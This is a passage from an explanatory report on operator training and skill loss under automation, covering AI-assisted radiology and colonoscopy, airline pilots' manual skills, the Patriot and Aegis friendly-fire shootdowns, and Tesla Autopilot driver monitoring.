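An update that improves the AI can still make operators' training harmful. For example, the developer of the scan-reading AI might fix its problem with dense tissue, but the new version might do badly on scans of patients with implants.

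| Type of scan | Share of scans | Old version right | New version right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 95% | 97% |
| Dense tissue | 10% | 60% | 95% |
| Implants | 10% | 95% | 60% |

The new version is right 93.1% of the time overall, compared with 91.5% for the old one. The radiologist's results depend on which scans she reads herself.

| What the radiologist does | Right with the old version | Right with the new version |
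|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 91.5% | 93.1% |
| Reads dense-tissue scans herself | 93.5% | 91.6% |
| Reads implant scans herself | 90.0% | 95.1% |

A radiologist who trained on the old version sees her accuracy fall from 93.5% to 91.6%, even though the AI has improved. She now does worse than an untrained colleague who always follows the AI. With up-to-date training, she would have reached 95.1%. She would see no sign of this on the screen and would take a long time to learn it from experience, because only one scan in ten has an implant and she may not find out for months which readings were wrong.

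A hospital can reduce this problem by refusing automatic updates and running each new version on a fixed set of past cases before staff use it. If the errors have moved from one kind of case to another, the hospital can tell staff which kind to stop checking and which to start checking. This is practical for software that reads scans but harder for a general chatbot, because the supplier may change it without notice and doctors ask it questions that no fixed set of cases covers.

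The research also goes out of date, some of it faster than the rest. The advice in the mammography and aircraft experiments did not come from a real AI, so a better model would not change how those participants responded to wrong advice, only how often people like them receive it. Changes in what people expect from AI may be a bigger problem, because the public survey dates from 2022 and people have since had several years to use chatbots and notice their mistakes.

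The trial in Pakistan used a model that OpenAI has since replaced. Its finding that trained doctors follow some wrong advice depends less on the model than the size of the loss does, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. They put errors in half the cases, so the average loss of 14 points amounts to 28 points per case with an error. If a newer model were wrong in one case in 20 and doctors lost the same 28 points on each of those cases, the average loss would be only 1.4 points. However, doctors might also check less if errors were rarer, and so lose more on each one, as the earlier research on reliable automation would predict.

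The 2024 GPT-4 result depends most on the model tested. Doctors gained only two points from access, but the study tested a single model when few doctors had much practice with such tools. A hospital deciding today whether to train its staff would need to repeat the comparison with the model it plans to use, and randomly assign training as well as access.

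## How do operators stay able to take over?

The most experienced radiologists were the hardest to mislead, probably because they had spent years reading scans without AI. A doctor or pilot who leaves a task to a machine may lose the skill or never acquire it. Without that skill, she is less able to take over when the machine stops or makes a mistake.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in process plants, where operators supervise automatic controllers. Her argument has four premises:

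1. Automation takes over the routine work.
2. Operators lose skills and knowledge that they do not use.
3. The employer keeps an operator to take over when the automation fails or meets a situation it can't handle.
4. Such cases are rare and usually harder than routine work.

It follows that the operator is least practised when she is needed most.

Operators' physical and mental skills both fade without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments. One who is out of practice overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around its target. She then can't easily tell whether a fault or her own handling is causing the swings. To diagnose a fault, she also needs knowledge of the process, which is harder to recall when she rarely uses it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first automated plants were relying on people who had once run them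 by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

Even if all four premises are true, automation can still make a plant safer. Suppose 1,000 operators each work 200 shifts a year. With a poor controller, each operator has to take over once every 50 shifts. That makes 4,000 takeovers a year, and if operators mishandle 2% of them, there are 80 failures. With a better controller, each operator takes over once every 2,000 shifts, or about once in ten years. Operators this out of practice might mishandle 10% of takeovers, but there would be only 100 takeovers a year and so ten failures. Training that restored the 2% rate would cut the ten to two. The argument therefore supports training operators rather than avoiding automation. Bainbridge herself concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

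### Hand-flying and thinking

The second premise is truer of some skills than of others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged about 17,800 flying hours, mostly in aircraft with a computer that manages the route.

Their hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (which displays the control movements a pilot should make) off. Even so, the pilots rarely strayed far from their assigned course, height or speed with both off. They had more trouble when only some of the automation was on. While climbing away from an abandoned approach, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets when they steered by hand but kept the flight director and automatic thrust. Without the flight director,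 they missed only two of 32.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the route computer. All but one could tune a radio beacon and fly to it, so they still knew how to use the equipment. But four did not set the final approach course printed on their charts, three descended below the minimum height, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the approach. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a navigation error.

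The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that would have warned of the failures.

| Pilots, of 16 | Altimeter | Heading indicator | All airspeed readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remarked that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Left the assigned height or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

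Nearly every pilot noticed each failure, but many did not work out what was wrong in time. All five who didn't check the other altimeters strayed from their assigned altitude, and so did seven of the 11 who checked. When the airspeed readings failed, as they had on Air France 447, half the pilots set off the stall warning four or more times.

Casner and colleagues did not test the pilots earlier in their careers or compare them with pilots who had flown without automation. Some of the pilots may never have been good at diagnosing odd instrument readings, and navigation may be harder than steering. An older experiment that the paper describes gives better evidence that pilots lose skills. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots still controlled the aircraft well, but their memory for procedures and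 other mental skills had deteriorated significantly.

Pilots can still get some mental practice while the automation flies if they follow what the computer is doing and check it against their charts. In one study, researchers asked pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more often also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Mind-wandering may cause pilots to lose skill, or less able pilots may find it harder to stay attentive.

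### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Doctors examine the bowel with a camera to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) asked whether doctors who use this software become worse at finding growths without it.

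Four Polish centres introduced the AI software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before its introduction and in the three months after. The 19 doctors who carried them out, with an average of almost 28 years' experience, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. This fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, although the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

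This observational study had no comparison group of centres that had not introduced AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The later patients were slightly younger, which would reduce the number of adenomas, but more of them were men, which would increase it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had needed the examination, so they could not fully adjust for differences in risk.

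The doctors may also have been busier in the later period, and doctors who hurry miss more. Even after the researchers excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre, the later period included 1,382, of which 734 used AI. That is at least 74% more than before.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. They may have got used to waiting for the software's marks and searched less actively on days without it. That would still harm patients, but a change of habit might reverse within days, while lost ability would take practice to rebuild. The average number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancerous, did not change, so the doctors may have missed mainly less dangerous growths.

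If the fall is real, trials may also overstate how much AI helps. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, which found that AI increased detection by 8.1 percentage points. In a reply printed with letters about their study, they point out that doctors in such trials may do worse without AI because they have been using it. In the extreme case, if every trial's comparison group had lost six points this way, AI would have added only about two. They describe their own study as a source of hypotheses, not a definitive result.

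A newer Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The measure was the number of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

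| Patients with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. But AI had not helped the experienced doctors, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. The results are also compatible with a fall in their detection rate from 28% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and their general improvement over the study could have hidden a loss of skill.

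The two studies may also be consistent with each other. The Polish doctors were switching between examinations with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any habit of waiting for the AI to mark polyps would have had time to disappear. The Norwegian count also left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it would not have shown a drop in detection limited to those.

There is less evidence on learners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies, but the study covered only six doctors. Sánchez concludes that the clinical evidence does not yet establish how much harm relying on AI causes or how long it lasts.

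### Practice without the machine

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift, or using a simulator where that is impractical. What operators practise matters as much as how often they practise. Eleven of the 16 pilots Casner and colleagues studied sometimes turned off the autopilot but kept the flight director on. This gives pilots practice in handling the controls but little in reading the instruments, because the flight director already calculates what to do. None of the pilots practised navigating without the route computer, the task in which they made their most serious mistakes. Casner and colleagues recommend some flying without the flight director and more frequent practice in navigation and diagnosis, for which an ordinary computer-based simulator may be enough.

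Clinicians have proposed something similar. In a letter replying to the Polish study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled periods of routine work or simulation with the AI turned off.

If the AI works, turning it off so that doctors can practise on real patients lowers detection. Suppose AI increases detection by eight percentage points, and a hospital turns it off for one examination in ten. Doctors will then find adenomas in 0.8 fewer patients per 100. If this practice prevents a six-point loss in unaided detection, the AI would have to be out of service for about 13% of examinations before the gain offset the loss. This calculation leaves out the possibility that a practised doctor may also find more of the growths that the AI misses while it is on. Still, a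 hospital could avoid most of the lost detections by having doctors practise on recorded examinations.

Practice also does not show an operator what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over does not have that time. Designers can help by making the automation hand over early and show its recent actions. Where a process can be stopped safely and cheaply, they can also make it shut down automatically.

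### Unexpected failures

Simulator sessions can prepare operators for failures that rarely happen at work, but only for those the trainer has thought of. Bainbridge wrote, "Unknown faults cannot be simulated." She recommended teaching general strategies instead of specific responses, and simulating events that the trainer knows about but the trainee does not.

Some evidence suggests that practice with familiar failures does not carry over well to other failures. Seven of the 16 pilots in the 747 study said their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, yet they handled the three failures no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures, citing their own earlier study of training for abnormal events. The pilot study's evidence is weak because the sample was small and the pilots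 themselves reported what they had practised. The Berlin experiments on failure exposure also suggest poor carry-over, since students seemed to check only the function they had seen fail.

Predictable training sessions don't give operators practice at recognising a failure or choosing between explanations for it. A pilot who knows that an engine will fail just after take-off practises only the response. A trainer can restore the missing steps by varying the type of failure, its timing and its first symptom, and by including flights on which nothing fails. For instance, a blocked airspeed sensor could first appear as a sudden drop in indicated speed in one session and as a slow rise during a climb in another.

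Training for surprise also has to cover the first few seconds, before the pilot knows what is wrong. Bainbridge thought operators could "buy time" with responses they had practised until they were automatic. In the 747 simulator, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added thrust. Nearly all of them had noticed that something was wrong, so a course for these pilots should concentrate on keeping the aircraft under control, comparing independent instruments and working out which to believe.

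To find out whether a course on handling failures works, an airline has to test pilots on a failure they have not rehearsed. If it tests them on the failures in the course, a pilot who has memorised the responses will look as well prepared as one who can diagnose a new problem.

### What safety groups advise on manual flying

Safety bodies broadly agree that pilots should keep flying by hand. In 2026 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ranked aircraft upset, in which an aircraft unintentionally enters a state such as an extreme bank, as the highest-risk area for commercial air transport. EASA's *Conversation Aviation* (2026) lists degraded manual flying skills among the influences on this risk, along with mode confusion and high workload. RASG-PA (2024), a safety group for the Americas, reports an airline-industry survey of 5,650 respondents. The survey concluded that pilots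 can lose manual skills without regular practice and should be able to revert to hand-flying when conditions allow. It recorded pilots' opinions and did not measure their skills.

The US General Aviation Joint Safety Committee issued a similar warning on 16 November 2026 to pilots outside the airlines. Walsh (2026), in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, reports that the committee linked reliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skill to accidents in which a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground, water or an obstacle. The committee advises pilots to learn the limits of their automation, know how to disconnect it quickly, fly by hand regularly and take recurrent training.

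According to the committee, there are about 40 such accidents in a typical year, and roughly half are fatal. These figures cover all causes, so they do not show how many accidents involved automation or lost skill. In a study of 41 of them, 11 involved pilots flying by sight who continued into cloud or poor visibility, and all 11 were fatal. Six of those pilots held a qualification to fly on instruments, so they had once shown the skill they needed, but the figures do not show whether they still had it. The committee credits better cockpit technology with reducing these accidents overall.

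The warning also describes how an autopilot can hide a growing problem. When ice builds up on the wings, the autopilot adjusts the controls to hold height, so the pilot may notice nothing until the autopilot can no longer compensate. Bainbridge described the same effect in process plants. Regular hand-flying would let a pilot feel the change earlier, and would help her control the aircraft if the autopilot disconnected.

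But advice to fly by hand addresses only some of the skills pilots lose. A pilot could follow it on every flight and still get no practice navigating without the computer or making sense of faulty instruments.

### Which skills can operators let go?

Operators have limited time to practise, and some skills are no longer worth keeping. Van de Sande and colleagues describe the Polish result as possible "skill reallocation". With AI looking for polyps, a doctor may spend less effort searching each image and more on exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding which growths matter. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading. In *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) accept that people may not need to maintain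 a skill if AI becomes nearly perfect at it in almost all circumstances. They doubt that medicine will reach this point, because new diseases and unusual patients keep appearing.

A simple test is whether the operator must do the task when the machine cannot, which depends on how the machine fails and whether the work can wait.

| Task | What happens when the machine cannot do it | Must the operator keep the skill? |
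|---|---|---|
| Flying an airliner by hand | The autopilot shuts off and the aircraft has to keep flying | Yes |
| Finding polyps | The software misses one without any sign | Yes |
| Stabilising a plant that can stop safely and cheaply | The plant shuts itself down | Probably not |
| Responding to a reactor fault within seconds | No person could act in time | No, the plant needs a reliable automatic response |

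The second case is easy to get wrong. A hospital that can postpone routine colonoscopies whenever its software is down still needs doctors who can find polyps unaided, because the software can also miss a polyp while it appears to be working, and then only the doctor can find it.

The test works best on small parts of a job. Airline pilots might safely forget how to tune a radio beacon if the aircraft had enough independent navigation systems. They would still need to know roughly where they were and what came next, because otherwise they could not tell when a navigation system was wrong.

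Operators are poorly placed to judge whether they still have a skill. Macnamara and colleagues argue that a surgeon who keeps getting good results with an AI assistant may not realise that she would do worse without it. van de Sande and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately. This is hard to do for one doctor, because a hospital would need about 825 unaided examinations before introducing AI and as many after to have an 80% chance of identifying a fall in the doctor's detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 Polish doctors averaged about 42 before and 34 after. The hospital could instead pool results across doctors, or regularly test each doctor on recorded examinations in which it already knows where the polyps are.

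## Can doctrine, staffing and training change how crews use similar technology?

Employers usually decide how much practice operators get, how many colleagues share the work and which mode the machine starts in. In the same study that contrasted Airbus with Boeing, Kahn and colleagues compared how two US armed services run similar weapons. The Army's Patriot is a land-based missile battery, and the Navy's Aegis is a combat system on warships. Both track incoming aircraft and missiles by radar, both can fire without a person's approval, and crews of both have shot down aircraft that were no threat. Kahn and colleagues conclude that doctrine (a service's written guidance on how to fight), staffing and training can create a bias, with the Army's choices favouring the machine's decisions and the Navy's favouring human ones.

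### Similar modes, different rules

Both systems let the crew hand over more or less of the work.

| Who does what | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Crew identifies each aircraft or missile | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Computer identifies it | Automatic identification | Identification rules that the crew can switch on separately |
| Computer picks out threats and crew fires | Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM |
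| Computer fires unless someone stops it | Automatic engagement | Auto-Special |

Both also use identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the crew's equipment sends a radio signal and a friendly aircraft's equipment replies automatically.

The two systems differ in design, though. An Aegis crew can have the computer send IFF queries within one area while they do the rest of the identification by hand. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points where operators can influence an engagement. Some of what Kahn and colleagues attribute to the two organisations may come from this difference.

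Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in more cluttered airspace where mistaken identity is more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews did use it in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles left them too little time to run each engagement themselves. By 2002, official guidance had made automatic engagement the default.

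According to Hawley, the Army staffed its crews with less experienced people after 1991 and trained them less, and operators moved on to other jobs before they became proficient. On an Aegis ship, by contrast, several qualified officers and enlisted sailors help identify each contact, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual that warns sailors that IFF (identification friend or foe) may be malfunctioning.

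The evidence about the two services is uneven, because much of what we know about Army training comes from accident investigations, while the Navy manual describes what sailors ought to do. The manual also dates from three years after the Navy's own disaster, so it may reflect lessons learned from that disaster. It is less cautious than it first appears, because under its rules sailors who are short of time and cannot get the correct IFF reply must assume that the contact is an enemy.

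### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew fired in self-defence and killed both men on board the Tornado. The British inquiry, summarised in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement.

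The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Testers had already found that Patriot could misclassify aircraft as these missiles. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) reports that nobody had corrected the problem or included it in operators' training.

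The crew had about one minute to decide, and few ways to check the classification:

- They sent an encrypted IFF query and got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not show.
- They could not use the unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft shared, because the battery had not loaded it.
- They had poor contact with other units. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery.
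- They could wait. The inquiry found that if they had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The IFF query was a weaker check than it seemed. The lack of a reply was already one of the criteria the computer used to classify a track as a missile, so the crew learned nothing new when they got none. Waiting would have given them fresh evidence, but the Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their practice had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than on false alarms. Even so, the crew had reason to hurry, since a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them while they waited.

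Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode when the Tornado was shot down, whereas the Ministry of Defence states that the crew launched the missile. Kahn and colleagues also write that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was only in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the mistaken engagement. If the ministry's account is right, requiring a person's approval did not save the Tornado, because what the crew had learned led them to approve the shot.

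### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

Less than two weeks later, interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. Hawley reports that the tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare, but they were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Patriot's newer interceptor finds its target with its own seeker at the end of its flight. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 that happened to be there, killing the pilot.

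This was an automation surprise as well as misplaced trust. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. Commanders had also introduced the new procedure in the middle of a war, and it changed the meaning of a familiar order. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considers that unfair, partly because he doubts the crew ever knew they had engaged an aircraft.

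### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It judged missile defence a substantial success, because Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending and none caused damage or deaths. It also counted a third "friendly fire" incident, in which a US pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

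Hawley (2008), in *Avoiding Friendly Fire Incidents Through Performance Assessment*, reports that two of Patriot's 11 engagements (18%) were friendly fire. Ding gets 25% by adding a third incident, although Patriot was the target in that one. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down only about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. The 18% also combines Patriot's record against ballistic missiles with its record against anti-radiation missiles. If nine of the 11 engagements were against real ballistic missiles, the only "anti-radiation missile" that Patriot engaged was the Tornado.

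According to the Defense Science Board, a largely automatic system with operators who trusted it would suit a heavy missile attack, but it suited this war poorly. An invented example shows why. Suppose the computer mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, or about four across 41,000 flights, and that waiting 20 seconds before firing would expose three of those four errors but let 5% of real missiles through. That 5% would be many more missiles in a heavy attack than in this war.

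| | 9 real missiles | 900 real missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "missiles" that are friendly aircraft | 31% | 0.4% |
| Friendly aircraft saved by waiting | 3 | 3 |
| Real missiles let through by waiting | 0.5 | 45 |

Waiting is probably right in the first war and disastrous in the second, even with the same computer and the same crew. The Army had taught its crews one response for both. Crews needed to know how unlikely an anti-radiation missile was in the war they were fighting, and when they could safely wait. Telling them in general terms to trust the machine less would not have helped much.

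The Defense Science Board also blamed problems that no crew could have solved. IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence units shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone".

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian speedboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner appeared on its radar. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. About four minutes later, the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. An Iraqi jet had hit another US warship, the USS *Stark*, the year before, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend.

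According to Ding, the Navy's investigation found that Aegis had supplied accurate data showing the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off. The crew, however, reported that it was descending towards them. Kahn and colleagues treat this as the opposite of the Patriot failures, because a crew the Navy had taught to be sceptical of the system failed to trust it when it was right.

That interpretation requires the crew to have understood the data and discounted it. Ding's article describes several other ways they could have gone wrong:

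- **Expectation.** The official investigators thought that the crew expected an attack and unconsciously misread the evidence to fit.
- **The display.** Aegis showed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. To find out, an operator had to compare readings taken at different times, in her head or on paper, in the middle of a battle. She could also have mistaken the aircraft's shrinking distance for a falling altitude.
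- **A changed label.** Aegis gives each contact a track number. According to a later reconstruction by Kristen Ann Dotterway, a Navy captain, the computer may have given the airliner a new number and reassigned the old one to a US aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have heard, correctly, that the aircraft was descending.

Only the first of these looks much like bias, and the bias is towards an expected attack rather than against automation. If Dotterway is right, the crew may even have trusted Aegis completely and received accurate information about the wrong aircraft. Better training in scepticism would not have helped with that, but an alert that the track number had changed might have.

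### Does organisation explain the difference?

The comparison between the services is weak evidence. It includes only three mistaken shootdowns, two by Patriot and one by Aegis, which is the most even split possible. The missions also differed, since the *Vincennes* was in a gun battle at sea with an unidentified aircraft approaching, while the Patriot crews were defending ground troops under very heavy friendly air traffic. The West Point researchers gave cadets and the public the same task, but nobody did that with soldiers and sailors.

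We also can't tell from the accidents how often crews got it right. A fair comparison would count every occasion on which a friendly or civilian aircraft looked hostile, including those when the crew held fire. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, also examines the shootdowns of Malaysia Airlines flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine Airlines flight 752 in 2020. Adding such cases helps identify ways that crews can fail, but it cannot give a failure rate.

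Each service probably does not have a single attitude to automation. In 2017, ten sailors died when the crew of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* lost track of which station controlled its steering and propellers and the ship hit a tanker. According to Ding, investigators found that the crew had too little training on the navigation system. The Navy's emphasis on human judgement in air defence had evidently not ensured that crews were well prepared on the bridge.

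Changes within the Army are better evidence that rules affect behaviour, since the organisation and most of the equipment stayed the same. Crews went from avoiding automatic mode to using it by default. The standby rule then changed how they launched, but it also contributed to the second shootdown. After the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence, they did not fire again in that war.

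Doctrine can clearly change what crews do, but it is harder to tell whether this made anyone safer. No more ballistic missiles arrived after the Air Force's order, and Hawley points out that crews often have too little time to get permission before one hits. A rule that stopped every launch would prevent friendly fire, but it would also prevent crews from defending against real attacks.

### Is the software process to blame?

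Ding traces the cause further back, to how military software is developed. It usually follows a "waterfall" process, in which officials fix the requirements, contractors design and build to them, and operators try the result near the end, when changing the basic design is expensive. He argues that this process produces confusing displays, hides problems that operators would have found early, and leaves known problems unfixed.

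Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which developed Aegis, had served on ships with similar systems in the Vietnam War. In the 1970s he argued unsuccessfully for a display of how fast altitude was changing. He recalls that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. A government audit also criticised the realism of Aegis tests, because crews could often guess when a simulated threat would appear and from which direction. The audit was published three weeks after the shootdown but was based on interviews finished beforehand.

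In 1991, Patriot had the opposite kind of failure when it did not intercept a missile that killed 28 US soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error grew the longer the computer ran. Technical specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer on for so long.

The three mistaken shootdowns suggest remedies of both kinds.

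| Shootdown | Changes for the crew | Changes to the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Practice with false alarms, and in when to wait | Narrower missile criteria, a cockpit warning of IFF failure |
| F/A-18 | Practice with the standby procedure in automatic mode | A separate command to fire, removal of false tracks |
| Iran Air 655 | Practice identifying aircraft during a confused battle | A climb or descent indicator, an alert when a track number changes |

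Ding doubts that more experienced Patriot operators could have reduced the risk much, because poor IFF left them so little time and information. The British inquiry gives a reason to disagree, at least about the Tornado, because a crew who had learned to hold fire a little longer would probably not have shot it down. Ding's argument is stronger for the *Vincennes*, where even a good crew would have struggled to do the arithmetic the display required.

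His broader claim about the waterfall process is harder to test because, if most military software came from this process, so did most of the software that never contributed to an accident. His one contrasting case is a planning tool that the US Air Force's own programmers developed with frequent feedback from users. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the programmers fixed an overload within 12 hours. The case shows the value of a quick response, but, as Ding acknowledges, it covers a single mission, and a planning tool carries different risks from a missile battery.

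The two explanations also overlap. The Army accepted Patriot's design, chose its default mode and decided what crews would learn about its weaknesses. Training matters more when crews must work around flaws in the equipment, and it can cover only the flaws that somebody tells the trainers about.

### What the Army changed

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control over major actions, which would require new software, displays and training. *Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, recounts that the head of Army air defence asked the Army Research Laboratory in 2004 to look into crews' "unwarranted trust in automation". Hawley, who led that work, credits the Army with accepting that the system can be wrong, adding oversight of decisions to fire, and putting incidents like those of 2003 into training. Instructors now teach operators to question the computer's classifications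 and show them how. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes a training tool aimed at the same kind of decision.

Hawley thinks this falls well short of what is needed. He reported that, as of 2017, the Army had not substantially lengthened its courses and operators still changed jobs too soon to become expert. He is hardly neutral, since he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 without success, but he knew the system unusually well.

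The most direct evidence on results comes from operational tests of Patriot software upgrades. Hawley reports that crews in these tests still made mistakes like those of 2003, particularly when they faced something they had not rehearsed. The Berlin students had the same difficulty when they checked only the function they had seen fail. But Hawley gives no figures, so the crews may have improved a good deal and still made some of these mistakes. To find out, the Army would have to give crews unrehearsed scenarios that mix disguised friendly aircraft with real missiles, and count both the aircraft they shoot down and the missiles they let through.

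## Can design protect drivers who get no training?

The Army can lengthen a course or change its rules when crews misuse Patriot. But a carmaker sells to anyone who can pay, and the driver may be a relative or a renter who has never read the manual. The car's design therefore has to prevent most of the misuse that selection and training prevent elsewhere.

Partial automation (Level 2) steers the car and controls its speed. Tesla's version, Autopilot, combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver must do everything else, including watching the road, spotting hazards the system misses and taking over at once, perhaps without warning. Because the car handles most miles well, she may become complacent.

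Carmakers try to keep a driver's attention by monitoring her. A torque sensor measures whether her hands are twisting the steering wheel. If it detects no torque for a while, the car gives increasingly insistent warnings and may finally slow down or lock her out of the system. A camera can instead estimate where her head and eyes are pointing and start a timer when she looks away from the road. Hands-free systems need the camera because the driver's hands are off the wheel. Neither device can detect whether she has taken in what is in front of her.

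### The Autopilot investigation

In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a tractor-trailer crossing its path in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, investigated and found no defect. It noted that Tesla had added a "strike out" penalty that disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip if the driver ignored the alerts. But AgriNews (2023) reports that some drivers found the steering-wheel monitoring easy to fool, and more Teslas ran into emergency vehicles parked on highways. NHTSA opened a new investigation in 2021.

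NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes by the time it closed its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (NHTSA, 2024) excludes 489 of them, for example because another vehicle was at fault or the data were too poor. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. All 13 fatal crashes among the 467 were of this kind, and they killed 14 people.

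For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long the hazard had been visible. In 59 it was visible for at least five seconds, long enough to travel about 155 metres at 70 mph, and in 19 of those it was visible for ten seconds or more. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) also examined drivers' reactions in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

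These drivers had met Tesla's monitoring requirements and crashed anyway. NHTSA concluded that Tesla was an industry outlier because it had combined a weak driver engagement system with "permissive operating capabilities". The agency called the result foreseeable misuse, which means Tesla should have designed for drivers' inattention, much as Boeing should have allowed for how pilots would respond to MCAS.

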